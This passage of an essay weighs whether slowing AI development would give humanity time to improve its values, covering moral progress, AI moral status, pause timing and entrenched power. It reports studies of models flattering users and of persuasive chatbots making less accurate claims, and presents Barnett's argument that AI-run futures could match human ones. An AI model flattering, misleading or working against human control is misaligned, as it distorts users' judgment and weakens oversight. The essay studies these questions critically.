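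They give three explanations for the trend, each of which is a reason to doubt that it will continue by itself. The trend may be a single wave that happened to start in liberal countries, and a German victory in the Second World War could have started a different one. Countries may be conforming to each other for the sake of trade and peace. Or egalitarian values may be spreading because societies that hold them do better in a modern economy, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value.

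The last explanation is an argument for delay. If treating people as equals is economically advantageous because economies need educated and willing workers, moral progress is more likely while they still need them. Ten extra years before superintelligence might then improve people's values more than a hundred years after it. This is speculative, but it would be a reason to want the extra time before superintelligence, even if later generations had better tools for thinking.

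### Factory farming

Factory farming didn't exist in 1900. By 2025, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals a year, according to Forethought, and about 200 million chickens a day. If chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to, this may be one of the largest moral failures in history, and it grew in the same decades that attitudes to women and minorities improved.

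People's stated concern for animals didn't prevent this. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord pointed to Britain's improving standards for farmed animals and guessed that the share of vegetarians was rising. His host, Arden Koehler, told him the share had been "oddly flat". Brown considers eating meat the best modern analogy to slavery, because most people know about the cruelty and carry on anyway. He thinks people 30 or 120 years from now may wonder what was wrong with us.

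Factory farming differs from slavery in that animals can't campaign for themselves and technology might end the practice before anyone's values change. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) distinguishes narrow moral progress, which involves changes in people's moral attitudes, from wide moral progress, which includes improvements such as lower child mortality that may have other causes. Cheap meat grown from cells would be very valuable as wide progress. But it could leave people just as willing to mistreat a being when this is profitable and out of sight, and they might then mistreat digital minds too. Extra years would improve surviving futures more if people used them to change that attitude.

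### Progress or drift

It is hard to judge whether values have improved, because the people judging got their own values from the process they are judging. Forethought's essay calls it trivial that values have moved toward modern ones. If a society's values changed at random for 300 years, historians at the end would still see a long shift toward their own views. Any other endpoint would have looked just as good to the people who held those values.

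The score also depends on the moral theory. Moorhouse and MacAskill show this with total utilitarianism, which counts every additional happy life as a gain. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would have more than a billion people today. A total utilitarian could therefore see the shift to smaller families as an enormous loss, though hardly anyone considers it a moral failure.

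According to Musschenga and Meynen (2021), a change counts as progress only if the later state is better overall and the earlier state helped to cause it in the right way. An architect who makes random changes to a plan and happens to improve it hasn't made progress in designing the house. The second condition is easier to check, since historians can find out why people changed their minds even if philosophers disagree about whether they were right to.

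Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they see moral progress as people's beliefs getting closer to the truth. They can look for evidence of this as scientists do, for example by checking whether people from very different starting points independently move in the same direction. Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that very different societies have independently become more liberal over human history, and that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct.

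*From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan 2021) describes and criticises a rival explanation from Nathan Cofnas, that self-interest and its long-term effects led people to liberal values whether or not those values were true. Arvan objects that self-interest could still be a guide to moral truth if morality turned out to be what rational people would agree to for their own long-term good. Brown's history raises another problem for Huemer, because most countries abolished slavery under the influence of one powerful empire and so hardly count as independent evidence.

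Other philosophers think people invent values rather than discover them. Philip Kitcher treats ethics as a human invention for living together, and according to Rottschaefer (2012), he claims that moral realism can't account for moral progress. Kitcher counts a moral change as progress if it makes ethics better at solving the problems people invented it to solve, as ending a blood feud would.

How values change matters especially on these views. Attitudes to women improved partly because people gave up false beliefs about what women could do, and partly because women could speak and publish more freely. Few people who went through the change want to undo it. If instead a generation came to approve of something because a chatbot company profited from praising it, that would be drift, even if everyone involved was content. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that careful thought still helps if morality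 isn't objective, just as it would help people who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would converge, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, the correct morality may be so strange that people refuse to learn it or act on it. If it is false, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no reason to reach the same values. They compare people today to walkers who have gone ten metres from a common starting point and are still close together. After 100 miles, small differences in direction would take them far apart. If each step were random, the typical distance between them would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them about ten times as far apart.

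This is a bigger problem for a long reflection than for a ten-year slowdown. Over ten years, most of the gains would probably come from correcting factual mistakes and listening to people who had been ignored, which are improvements according to nearly every theory. A reflection lasting thousands of years would eventually run out of such gains, and its later centuries might add more disagreement than wisdom.

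### Stagnation

Some critics expect a long reflection to make people's thinking worse. In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post from 2022, the pseudonymous writer Larks argues that contact with reality corrects foolish beliefs, because a tribe that holds them fails at hunting and a company that holds them goes bankrupt. Without war, expansion and economic growth, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or because their believers punished dissenters. People could gain only at each other's expense, so they would use moral arguments to fight over resources. Larks admits that MacAskill doesn't clearly rule out growth, but thinks later generations might well read him as ruling it out.

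A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* has a related worry about long chains of reasoning that nobody tests against the world. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a twenty-step chain has about a 36% chance of being entirely right.

False beliefs do put people at a disadvantage in war and commerce, but mostly when the beliefs are about things like weapons, harvests and customers. Competition puts little pressure on anyone to consider those who can neither fight nor pay. Slave traders competed fiercely, as poultry farmers do now, with little pressure to consider the enslaved people or the birds. Larks's point about growth is stronger, because there is evidence for it.

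The economist Benjamin Friedman assembled much of that evidence in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that people judge their standard of living by comparing it both with their own past and with other people's. When most families are better off than they used to be, they care less about staying ahead of others and are more willing to let immigrants and minorities rise. When incomes stagnate, people can feel well off only by comparing themselves with others.

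Friedman supports this with the history of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In America, hard times from about 1880 to the mid-1890s coincided with new segregation laws and hostility to immigrants, while the boom after 1945 brought the civil rights laws. He concedes one major exception, the Depression of the 1930s, when Americans responded to collapsing incomes with the New Deal. In Germany, the same Depression helped Hitler take power. A few turning points in a few countries can't establish a general law, particularly when the historian decides which events count as open and tolerant.

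Later studies with more data support parts of the thesis. Markus Brückner and Hans Peter Grüner studied 16 European countries from 1970 to 2002 and found that when growth fell by one percentage point, the vote share of right-wing and nationalist parties rose by up to one point. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. It reports that far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30% after financial crises, with no comparable effect after ordinary recessions. Robert Andersen and Tina Fetner (2008) studied 35 democracies and found that people in richer countries were more tolerant of homosexuality, but less so where incomes were very unequal.

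Votes for the far right are only a rough measure of values. Falling incomes seem to make people more hostile to outsiders on average, but some values improve in bad times. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% in 2009 to 53% in 2011, while many families were still recovering from the worst recession since the 1930s.

An AI slowdown wouldn't have to cause stagnation. Income per person in postwar America grew by 2% to 2.5% a year without AI, and that was enough for the effect Friedman describes. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing systems during a slowdown. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that supporters of a pause should promise this, with continued funding to apply current models to medicine and manufacturing. A fast transition might do worse by Friedman's standard. If the owners of AI collected most of the gains while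 wages stood still, as they nearly did for decades in industrial Britain, most families would feel no better off even though output soared.

A long reflection is harder to defend against this objection. At 2% a year, an economy grows by 22% in ten years but about 400-million-fold in a thousand. Growth on that scale is hard to imagine for a civilisation that hasn't left its own solar system. Growth would have to stop at some point, and people would have to remain generous without it. Nobody knows whether a modern society can do that for centuries.

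### Whether AI systems matter morally

Ten years might bring real progress on whether AI systems have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. The question is new enough that most of the easy progress has yet to be made, and the answer depends partly on facts that researchers can investigate.

Asking AI systems whether they are conscious won't settle the question, because a language model learns to talk about feelings from human writing, and its developer can then train it to claim or deny them. Researchers therefore study how the systems work inside. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues listed 14 features that leading scientific theories connect with consciousness, such as a shared workspace that makes information available to the whole system. They concluded that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious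 technical barrier to building one.

The list is only as reliable as the theories behind it, and testing those takes years. In 2018, supporters of two leading theories agreed on experiments for which the theories made different predictions. Several laboratories then tested 256 people, and the final results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted parts of both theories. A two-year transition to superintelligence would end years before such a project finished, while a fifteen-year transition would leave time for two in a row.

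The treatment of pain in newborn babies is an encouraging precedent. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because many doctors believed that babies couldn't feel pain as adults do. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues published a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had weaker stress reactions and fewer complications afterwards. Professional bodies changed their advice within months, and hospitals followed over the next few years. The babies couldn't argue their own case, but some of their parents campaigned loudly. The owner of a digital mind may have less reason to campaign for it, because they may lose money if it turns out to matter morally.

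Even if scientists agreed on a theory of consciousness, that wouldn't fully settle how people should treat digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe digital minds designed to enjoy serving people and never complain. Scientists might be able to establish that the enjoyment was real, but not whether it was wrong to create such a servant. People would also have to decide whether a thousand identical copies of a mind matter a thousand times as much as one. Ten years of debate probably wouldn't bring agreement on these questions, but it could rule out some bad answers and persuade legislators not to make any answer permanent.

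Public opinion could also drift during those years. Millions of people talk to AI companions, and a companion's charm may lead many of them to believe it has feelings. The same people might not care about a system that sorts invoices, whether or not it has feelings. A slowdown would allow as much time for this attachment to spread as for the research to progress.

If Brown is right about abolition, good arguments for the moral status of AI wouldn't be enough, and the cause would also need supporters with other reasons to back it. Trade unions might be among them, since limits on the use of digital minds would also protect their members' jobs.

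## Whether to slow down now or once AI can help

The main argument for saving a slowdown until AI can help with the thinking is that people might then make more progress in the same amount of time. For example, philosophers, lawyers and scientists might need ten years to rule out a few bad answers about the rights of digital minds, but only one year if they could consult thousands of AI systems that reasoned as well as they did and ran around the clock. The main argument against waiting is that by then AI may have changed what people believe and who holds power, so that people can no longer use the time well.

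Whether waiting is better depends heavily on two unknowns, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a year of pausing with AI's help would be worth m years of pausing today, and let q be the chance that people will still be able to pause by then and to think clearly while they do. If a later pause is worth nothing unless both conditions hold, a year of it is worth m × q years of pausing today, on average. Waiting is then better if q is above 10% when m is 10, but q must be above 83% when m is 1.2. A later pause in which AI misled everyone could be worse than no pause.

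### The exchange between Dai and Davidson

In April 2026 the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, devoted a week to MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). Fin Moorhouse took readers' questions in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*. Wei Dai asked there why MacAskill wants a pause only after AI has reached roughly human level, even though he expects surviving futures to lose most of their potential value. Dai sided with the campaigner Holly Elmore, who wants a pause now. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Moorhouse's at Forethought, replied to him.

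Dai mainly argued that people lose opportunities to shape AI as it develops. Few people work on improving surviving futures, so without a pause they will permanently miss most of the early opportunities. During a pause they could study how philosophy makes progress and how to make AI better at it. They could also look for ways to make safe AI systems that want to do what is right but are unsure what that is, and persuade companies to consider building them. The first human-level AIs might then advise people critically on moral questions, rather than doing whatever people seem to want and flattering those who ask for advice.

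Davidson replied that a pause would do more for every item on this list, "plausibly by 10x", if it happened once AI was capable enough to help. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He called these views very tentative and accepted Elmore's point that arguing about the date might make any pause less likely.

Dai then asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would create the infrastructure and the precedent for another. If the early pause lasted until people could build AIs that were good at philosophy and strategy, later pauses would be much easier to arrange and more productive. He conceded that if the world has the will for only one short pause, the best time for it is unclear.

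Davidson had been thinking along similar lines. He pictured only a limited amount of pausing being possible, which makes sense if less responsible developers would catch up, or if people now alive would object to a long wait. He granted that one pause might lead to another, but feared it would make another less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. He thought pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

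He is probably right about a short pause. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a week later the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training more powerful models. Hardly anyone was working on the questions Dai lists at the time, and GPT-4 couldn't have done much of the work for them. But Dai wants the first pause to last until people have solved a particular problem, which could take decades. Even if a six-month pause in 2023 would have achieved nothing, that is weak evidence against a pause of the kind Dai wants.

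The history of nuclear testing gives some support to Dai's argument about precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and soon set off the largest bomb ever built, so the pause looked like a failure. But in August 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. Negotiators had done much of the preparatory work in the earlier talks, although the Cuban Missile Crisis had also frightened the three governments in the meantime.

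If AI progress has sped up as much as METR estimates, Davidson's two years may also involve more AI progress than they seem to. The best time for a late pause could pass while diplomats were still discussing it.

### Questions with no answer key

Dai's deeper objection is that more capable AI may not be much better at the thinking that matters here. Developers train AI with huge amounts of data or with fast feedback. A computer can test whether a program runs or check a mathematical proof, but no similar test exists for whether an owner may switch off a digital mind. Moorhouse conceded in the same thread that moral reasoning is hard to train because people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, though he saw no reason why AI couldn't do it in principle.

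If Dai is right, by the time a late pause began, AI would have sped up science, weapons research and the manipulation of voters far more than it had sped up ethics. People would have better tools than today, but they would also face more urgent decisions and understand them less well. Dai expects most of the philosophical problems to be far from solved when the transition comes, and complains that AI researchers hardly seem to care.

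He also thinks AI could slow philosophy down in absolute terms, by getting better at producing convincing arguments faster than it gets better at producing correct ones. In an invented example, a field produces 100 promising arguments a year, 20 of them sound, and its experts have time to examine all 100. AI then raises the number of promising arguments to 1,000 without adding any sound ones. If the experts still have time for only 100 and can't tell in advance which to read, they find about two sound arguments a year instead of 20.

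Davidson replied that philosophy needs only thought, while science has to wait for experiments. He therefore expects AI to speed up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics and coding, but more than science. Dai has elsewhere called it plausible that philosophy would gain more than science for this reason. Davidson admitted that AI won't speed up philosophy at all if it can't do philosophy properly, though he thought AI had been fairly good at it so far.

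The reply is convincing for some of the work. AI could search for contradictions in a theory of rights, or collect every known objection to it, in an afternoon. It would help less with questions that depend partly on experiments, such as which systems are conscious. Legal change also requires hearings and votes, so even excellent advice, produced ten times faster, might speed up a legislature only a little.

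In another discussion, a commenter asked MacAskill whether he thought people should hand such questions over to AI entirely. One argument for doing so is that politicians and executives will otherwise make the big decisions, and Claude, Anthropic's model, may already reason better about philosophy than they do. Dai responded that AI might give different people different answers. He wondered what answers Elon Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his own company's model. Dai has also come to think that good strategic advice could matter even more than good philosophy, since a leader could ask a competent adviser which questions to ask next. But the leader would still need a way to know that the adviser was competent.

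### What the tests measure

Nobody can grade an AI's answer to whether utilitarianism is true. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) instead test how well models judge arguments, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on which objections to it are good.

One of their examples is a supposed proof that facts alone can tell us what we ought to do. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. A weak objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what someone believes. Three human experts rated this objection's strength between 0 and 0.1 out of 1. Claude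 Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9. The researchers describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

Models have improved since. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader measure. Judging arguments makes up 60% of the score. Consistency, such as never rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone, makes up 20%. The other 20% comes from decision theory puzzles about agents that face predictions of their own behaviour or copies of themselves. Random guessing scores 0, and the researchers put the realistic maximum at about 91 because human ratings are noisy. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

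This trend is the best evidence for Davidson's view that AI help with philosophy will be better in two years. But the test of how well models judge arguments relies heavily on one researcher, Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all of the arguments. Colleagues also rated some of them, and the human raters agreed with each other more closely than the models agreed with them. A model can also be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The index doesn't yet test whether models can come up with good arguments of their own.

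Models do much worse at choosing what to work on, which is closer to strategy. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Ten safety researchers had scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points above the other. Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

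With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. All the other models scored within the range of chance, including Claude Opus 5, which had led the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Baig and colleagues found that some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

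The human figure should also be treated with some caution. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals and discarded doubtful cases. They had an hour to talk over each batch of five questions with a colleague, while the models judged alone. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong thought neither side had the resources to form a considered opinion. The test also measures agreement with ten people about one field, so a model's score may not indicate whether it would give good advice about the rights of digital minds.

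*IdeaTaste* (2026) is a broader study. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which the researchers compared with what scientists published in 2026. The models often found the right topics and methods but rarely the concrete approaches that scientists went on to use. Expert reviewers, who didn't know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest marks to those that didn't resemble any human paper. This suggests that the models didn't differ from the scientists because they had better ideas.

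AI does much better at research when it can measure its own success, as Dai predicted. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception. Each kind had a public test that the systems could use to measure their progress, and the best methods worked well. As of late 2026, AI can help a philosopher check arguments, but there is little evidence that it can identify which questions deserve a year of a government's time.

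### Flattery and persuasion

Dai's fear of persuasive errors depends on how people respond to AI, which none of these tests measures but several studies from 2025 do. Danica Dillion and her colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. The advice may have been good, or it may only have sounded good. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder found that models of the same period tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

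Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can worsen people's judgment. Myra Cheng and her colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers better and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

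Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues tested how well chatbots could persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political issues. The training and instructions that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is close to the mechanism Dai describes, although the study involved short conversations about politics rather than years of work in philosophy.

Developers can measure sycophancy, one of the failures Chen and colleagues gave as examples, so they can reduce it. An early pause could give developers time to do this before billions of people rely on AI for advice. But a model that no longer flatters its users may still be wrong about ethics. Cooper and colleagues suggested in 2025 that safety training could even make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, as philosophers must.

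### A pause or a slower pace

Davidson also asked Dai to compare a pause with a slower pace that adds the same total delay. He leaned towards the slower pace, because developers could deal with problems as they arose and would have better models for work on philosophical ability.

In an invented example, AI passes through three one-year stages on the way to superintelligence. It is first like today's AI, then somewhat better at hard thinking, then roughly human-level. Governments can add three years in total by pausing at once, developing at half speed throughout, or pausing at human level. Every doubling of the time spent at a stage adds the same value, in line with MacAskill's suggestion of diminishing returns.

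If AI becomes steadily more helpful, a doubling might be worth 1 point with today's AI, 3 at the next stage and 10 at human level. If it becomes steadily more misleading, the values might be 1, 0.5 and −1.

| Use of the three extra years | Years at each stage | Points if AI helps | Points if AI misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause now | 4, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Half speed throughout | 2, 2, 2 | 14 | 0.5 |
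| Pause at human level | 1, 1, 4 | 20 | −2 |

On these numbers, pausing now is best if the chance that AI will be helpful is below 11%, waiting to pause until AI reaches human level is best if it is above 29%, and half speed is best in between. The late pause does well because its possible gain is much larger than its possible harm. If misleading advice from human-level AI did 10 points of damage per doubling, as much as good advice would add, the late pause would beat the early one only if the chance of AI being helpful were above 55%. Misleading advice could do that much damage if it led people to lock in a bad answer.

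The table leaves out some advantages of going slowly. Going slowly doesn't require anyone to recognise when AI reaches human level. That will be hard because AI's abilities are so uneven, as the gap between its scores for judging arguments and for choosing research shows. Courts and schools would also get some experience with each stage of AI. A pause can end in a sudden jump in AI's abilities if chips and training methods keep improving during it. A limit on computing power would reduce this problem, but training methods would still improve.

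A pause is easier to verify and negotiate than a slowdown. Inspectors can tell more easily whether a data centre has stopped than whether it is working at half speed. A complete stop also gives negotiators a clear rule. To set a slower pace, everyone would have to agree on how to measure progress, and Pachocki and Kaplan already disagree about loss.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) favours a late pause. He sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, and then be ready to slow down before deploying it fully.

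Bostrom's simplest model compares lifespans. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligent medicine could raise this to 1,400. If launching superintelligence at once has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises the average years remaining if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime.

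He then divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and the time after. He expects a burst of safety progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", once researchers can study the real system and use its help. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid gains. In many versions of the model, the best pause therefore begins when AGI arrives and lasts from a few months to a few years. Sometimes it is worth speeding up development before AGI to reach the windfall sooner.

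Bostrom's analysis doesn't settle which timing would make surviving futures better. He counts only benefits to people who already exist, leaving future generations to later work, and he sets aside the moral status of digital minds. His case for moving quickly depends on the deaths of people now living and, in most versions of the model, on a 3% yearly discount on later benefits. If we consider the whole long-run future, a ten-year delay loses almost nothing unless we apply the same kind of discount, so there is little reason to hurry.

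The case for slowing down late is stronger, because it depends on when people learn fastest. Bostrom shares Davidson's worry that pausing too early would look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. But he points out that a late pause might be short. If the leading company stops alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, and the current lead is only a few months. At Davidson's rate of ten to one, a three-month pause with AI's help would achieve as much as two and a half years of pausing today.

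Having a human-level system to study would also help with some moral questions more than others. Researchers could examine it for the features that theories of consciousness describe, which nobody can do before it exists. They would learn much less from it about who should own other planets, and three months would be very little time to consult everyone else on that.

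## Whether delay entrenches present powers and values

Any slowdown, early or late, needs people to enforce it. These enforcers would hold power while humanity decides who controls AI and whose interests count, and they might prefer answers that keep them in charge. Critics of delay therefore expect it to entrench present institutions, powers or values, making them harder to replace. Supporters reply that a fast transition would give even more power to even fewer people.

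### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which wants to automate all work, set out the objection in 2025. He was answering someone who had suggested a pause to give people time to design more cooperative AIs. The pause was meant to make the future better, even by the standards of someone who doesn't put human survival first.

Barnett points out that people don't automatically use extra time well. Supporters of a delay have to show that people would use those years to make AI better by an impartial standard, since they could also make it worse. This is an empirical claim, and the record is uneven, as Ireland's quick abortion referendum and Europe's late AI rules show.

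He then argues that the people in control would shape AI to suit themselves. Aligning AI with human interests could in practice mean preserving particular biases, the existing social order and a narrow range of moral views. This is also an empirical prediction about how officials and companies would behave. It is plausible, but the same temptation exists without a pause, since a company that trains a model in three months also chooses the model's values. A pause would worsen the problem if a few governments took over those choices in secret, and reduce it if outsiders had time to learn about the choices and object.

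The next step in the argument depends on Barnett's moral views. He suspects that "human control" mainly means keeping one species dominant. If AIs have interests that matter morally, a future where humans keep them as obedient tools could be worse than one that arrives sooner and leaves room for more variety. He has also argued that a civilisation of AIs that replaced humanity might be as valuable as a human one, and compared the change to one generation giving way to the next. A critic called this a very strong claim made without evidence. Barnett replied that nobody has good evidence either way, so people should suspend judgment instead of assuming AIs would create less value.

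A future in which AIs replace humanity isn't a surviving future, but a milder version of his point applies to futures in which humans and AIs coexist. Someone might accept that humans should survive and still doubt that humans should make every decision.

Suspending judgment seems to favour delay, though. Suppose a future run by humans is worth 1, and one in which humans share power with AIs is worth either 0 or 2, with equal probability. On average, both are worth 1. If people learn which value is right before they choose, they get 2 half the time and 1 the other half, or 1.5 on average. They lose this gain if whoever runs the delay ignores the answer, as Barnett fears. His moral argument against delay therefore depends on his political prediction being right.

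A fast transition wouldn't avoid the bias either, because the law already treats AI systems as property. Barnett would rather give AIs legal rights and a peaceful place in society. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib also favour rights for AI agents with their own goals. But they acknowledge in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that governments would first need ways to tell agents apart, police them and settle their disputes. That would probably take legislators and courts years.

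Finally, Barnett expects that enforcing a pause would require coercion, surveillance and social control, especially once the whole economy relies on AI. He thinks the controls would be far more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons, and he fears they would do lasting damage to freedom. This is another empirical claim, and it has some historical support. Britain introduced identity cards at the start of the Second World War and kept them for almost seven years after it ended. The police had got used to demanding them. The government dropped the cards in 1952, after a motorist refused to show his and a senior judge criticised the police demands.

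Nuclear inspections are a more encouraging precedent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have visited civilian nuclear plants for more than half a century without turning into a general surveillance service. They look for a few rare materials at known sites. AI training is similar for now, because the largest training runs need enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

Enforcing a pause becomes more intrusive as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, after five years inspectors would have to find sites with 1/243 as much of it. Governments could inspect ever smaller sites or restrict research that makes training more efficient, which would mean monitoring what scientists work on. Barnett's warning is therefore much more worrying for a twenty-year pause than for a two-year one.

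### The authority behind a long reflection

Robin Hanson makes a similar criticism of the long reflection in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argues that most irreversible changes come from many small choices that push in the same direction, rather than from a single dramatic decision, and that within a few decades the result would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks this coordination would deserve the name "world government".

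He doubts that this government would ever give up its power. People would grow used to a static world of philosophical discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could prevent it. For example, if ten major powers all had to agree, and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of ending the regime would be only about 11%.

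Ord calls this a "straw man", since he would delay only radical technologies and choices. *The Precipice* supports his reply. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that humanity could protect itself with "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" and warns that a single world state might lock in bad values.

This answers the charge that nothing could change, but part of Hanson's criticism still applies. Ord's examples of bold steps include genetic changes to human biology. Somebody would have to decide which technologies are radical and enforce those decisions in every country for centuries. Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone could do this without blocking ordinary economic growth, which itself brings radical change. They also question what would be new about a long reflection, because liberal societies have debated and revised their values for centuries.

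Hanson's objection is weaker against a slowdown of AI alone. He concedes that people might be able to slow change "in a few limited areas for limited times" to think about especially important decisions. A ten-year limit on training the most capable models fits that description fairly well, provided it does end.

### How stable societies seize up

A slowdown could also entrench powerful groups without anyone planning it. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson explained how this can happen, starting from the fact that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. If a rule costs 300 million people $10 a year each and brings ten companies $200 million each, the public loses $3 billion and the companies gain $2 billion. Each company will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly anyone will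 campaign against it to save $10.

Such groups do more harm when they represent only a small part of society. If a group's members earn 1% of the national income, they bear roughly 1% of any damage to the economy, so they can profit from a rule that costs society almost a hundred times what they gain. A trade union federation that covers half the workforce has much more reason to care about the damage.

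Olson thought interest groups take a long time to organise and rarely disband, so they accumulate in stable countries. They slow decisions, resist new technology and make laws more complicated. War, revolution or foreign occupation can destroy them. He used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew fast after 1945, while Britain, whose unions and professional bodies had survived the war, grew more slowly.

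A simpler explanation for those cases is that West Germany and Japan had more to rebuild and could copy existing technology. In a 1997 study of 29 market economies, Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer found no clear link between membership of such groups and growth. But in 2007 Jac Heckelman reviewed 25 years of statistical tests and concluded that the results, though mixed, favoured Olson on the whole. Stable democracies have also defeated entrenched groups without losing a war. Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 against the wishes of many landowners, and the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978 although most of the large airlines objected.

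Olson was writing about decades, so a five-year slowdown probably wouldn't change much by itself. The greater danger is rules that give someone a valuable privilege. In 1937 New York City limited the number of taxi licences. The number hardly changed for more than half a century, and by 2014 a single licence could sell for over $1 million. If governments capped the computing power used for training and allocated permits according to past use, today's leading AI companies would get a similar privilege. They could become the cap's strongest defenders, even long after the reasons for it had gone.

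The victors in West Germany and Japan wanted to build democracies, but a general or chief executive who came out on top of a sudden transition might not. This weakens any argument from Olson's theory that speed is good because it might sweep the old interest groups away.

### Whether democracy is getting stronger

The case for waiting also depends on whether governments are becoming fairer and more accountable in the meantime. The V-Dem Institute publishes the most detailed measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, using data from more than 4,200 experts. The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines free and fair elections with limits on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that the world's average score has fallen under every weighting of countries it used, though by very different amounts. The last column shows the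 average fall per year since the peak.

| How countries count | Peak score | Fall by 2025 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 0.8% |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1.6% |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | 1.8% |

The average person's level of democracy has fallen back to where it was in 1978. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 becoming more democratic, down from 27. For the first time in over fifty years, they do not class the United States as a liberal democracy. Its score for the legislature's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025.

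The main rival measure gives more encouraging results. EIU, the research arm of The Economist Group, scores 167 countries and territories from 0 to 10 on elections, government functioning, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. Its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) reports that an eight-year decline stopped in 2025, with almost three quarters of countries holding steady or improving. The average score rose only from 5.17 to 5.19, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). EIU also found a clear decline in the United States, but thinks the courts limited it to about 0.2 points.

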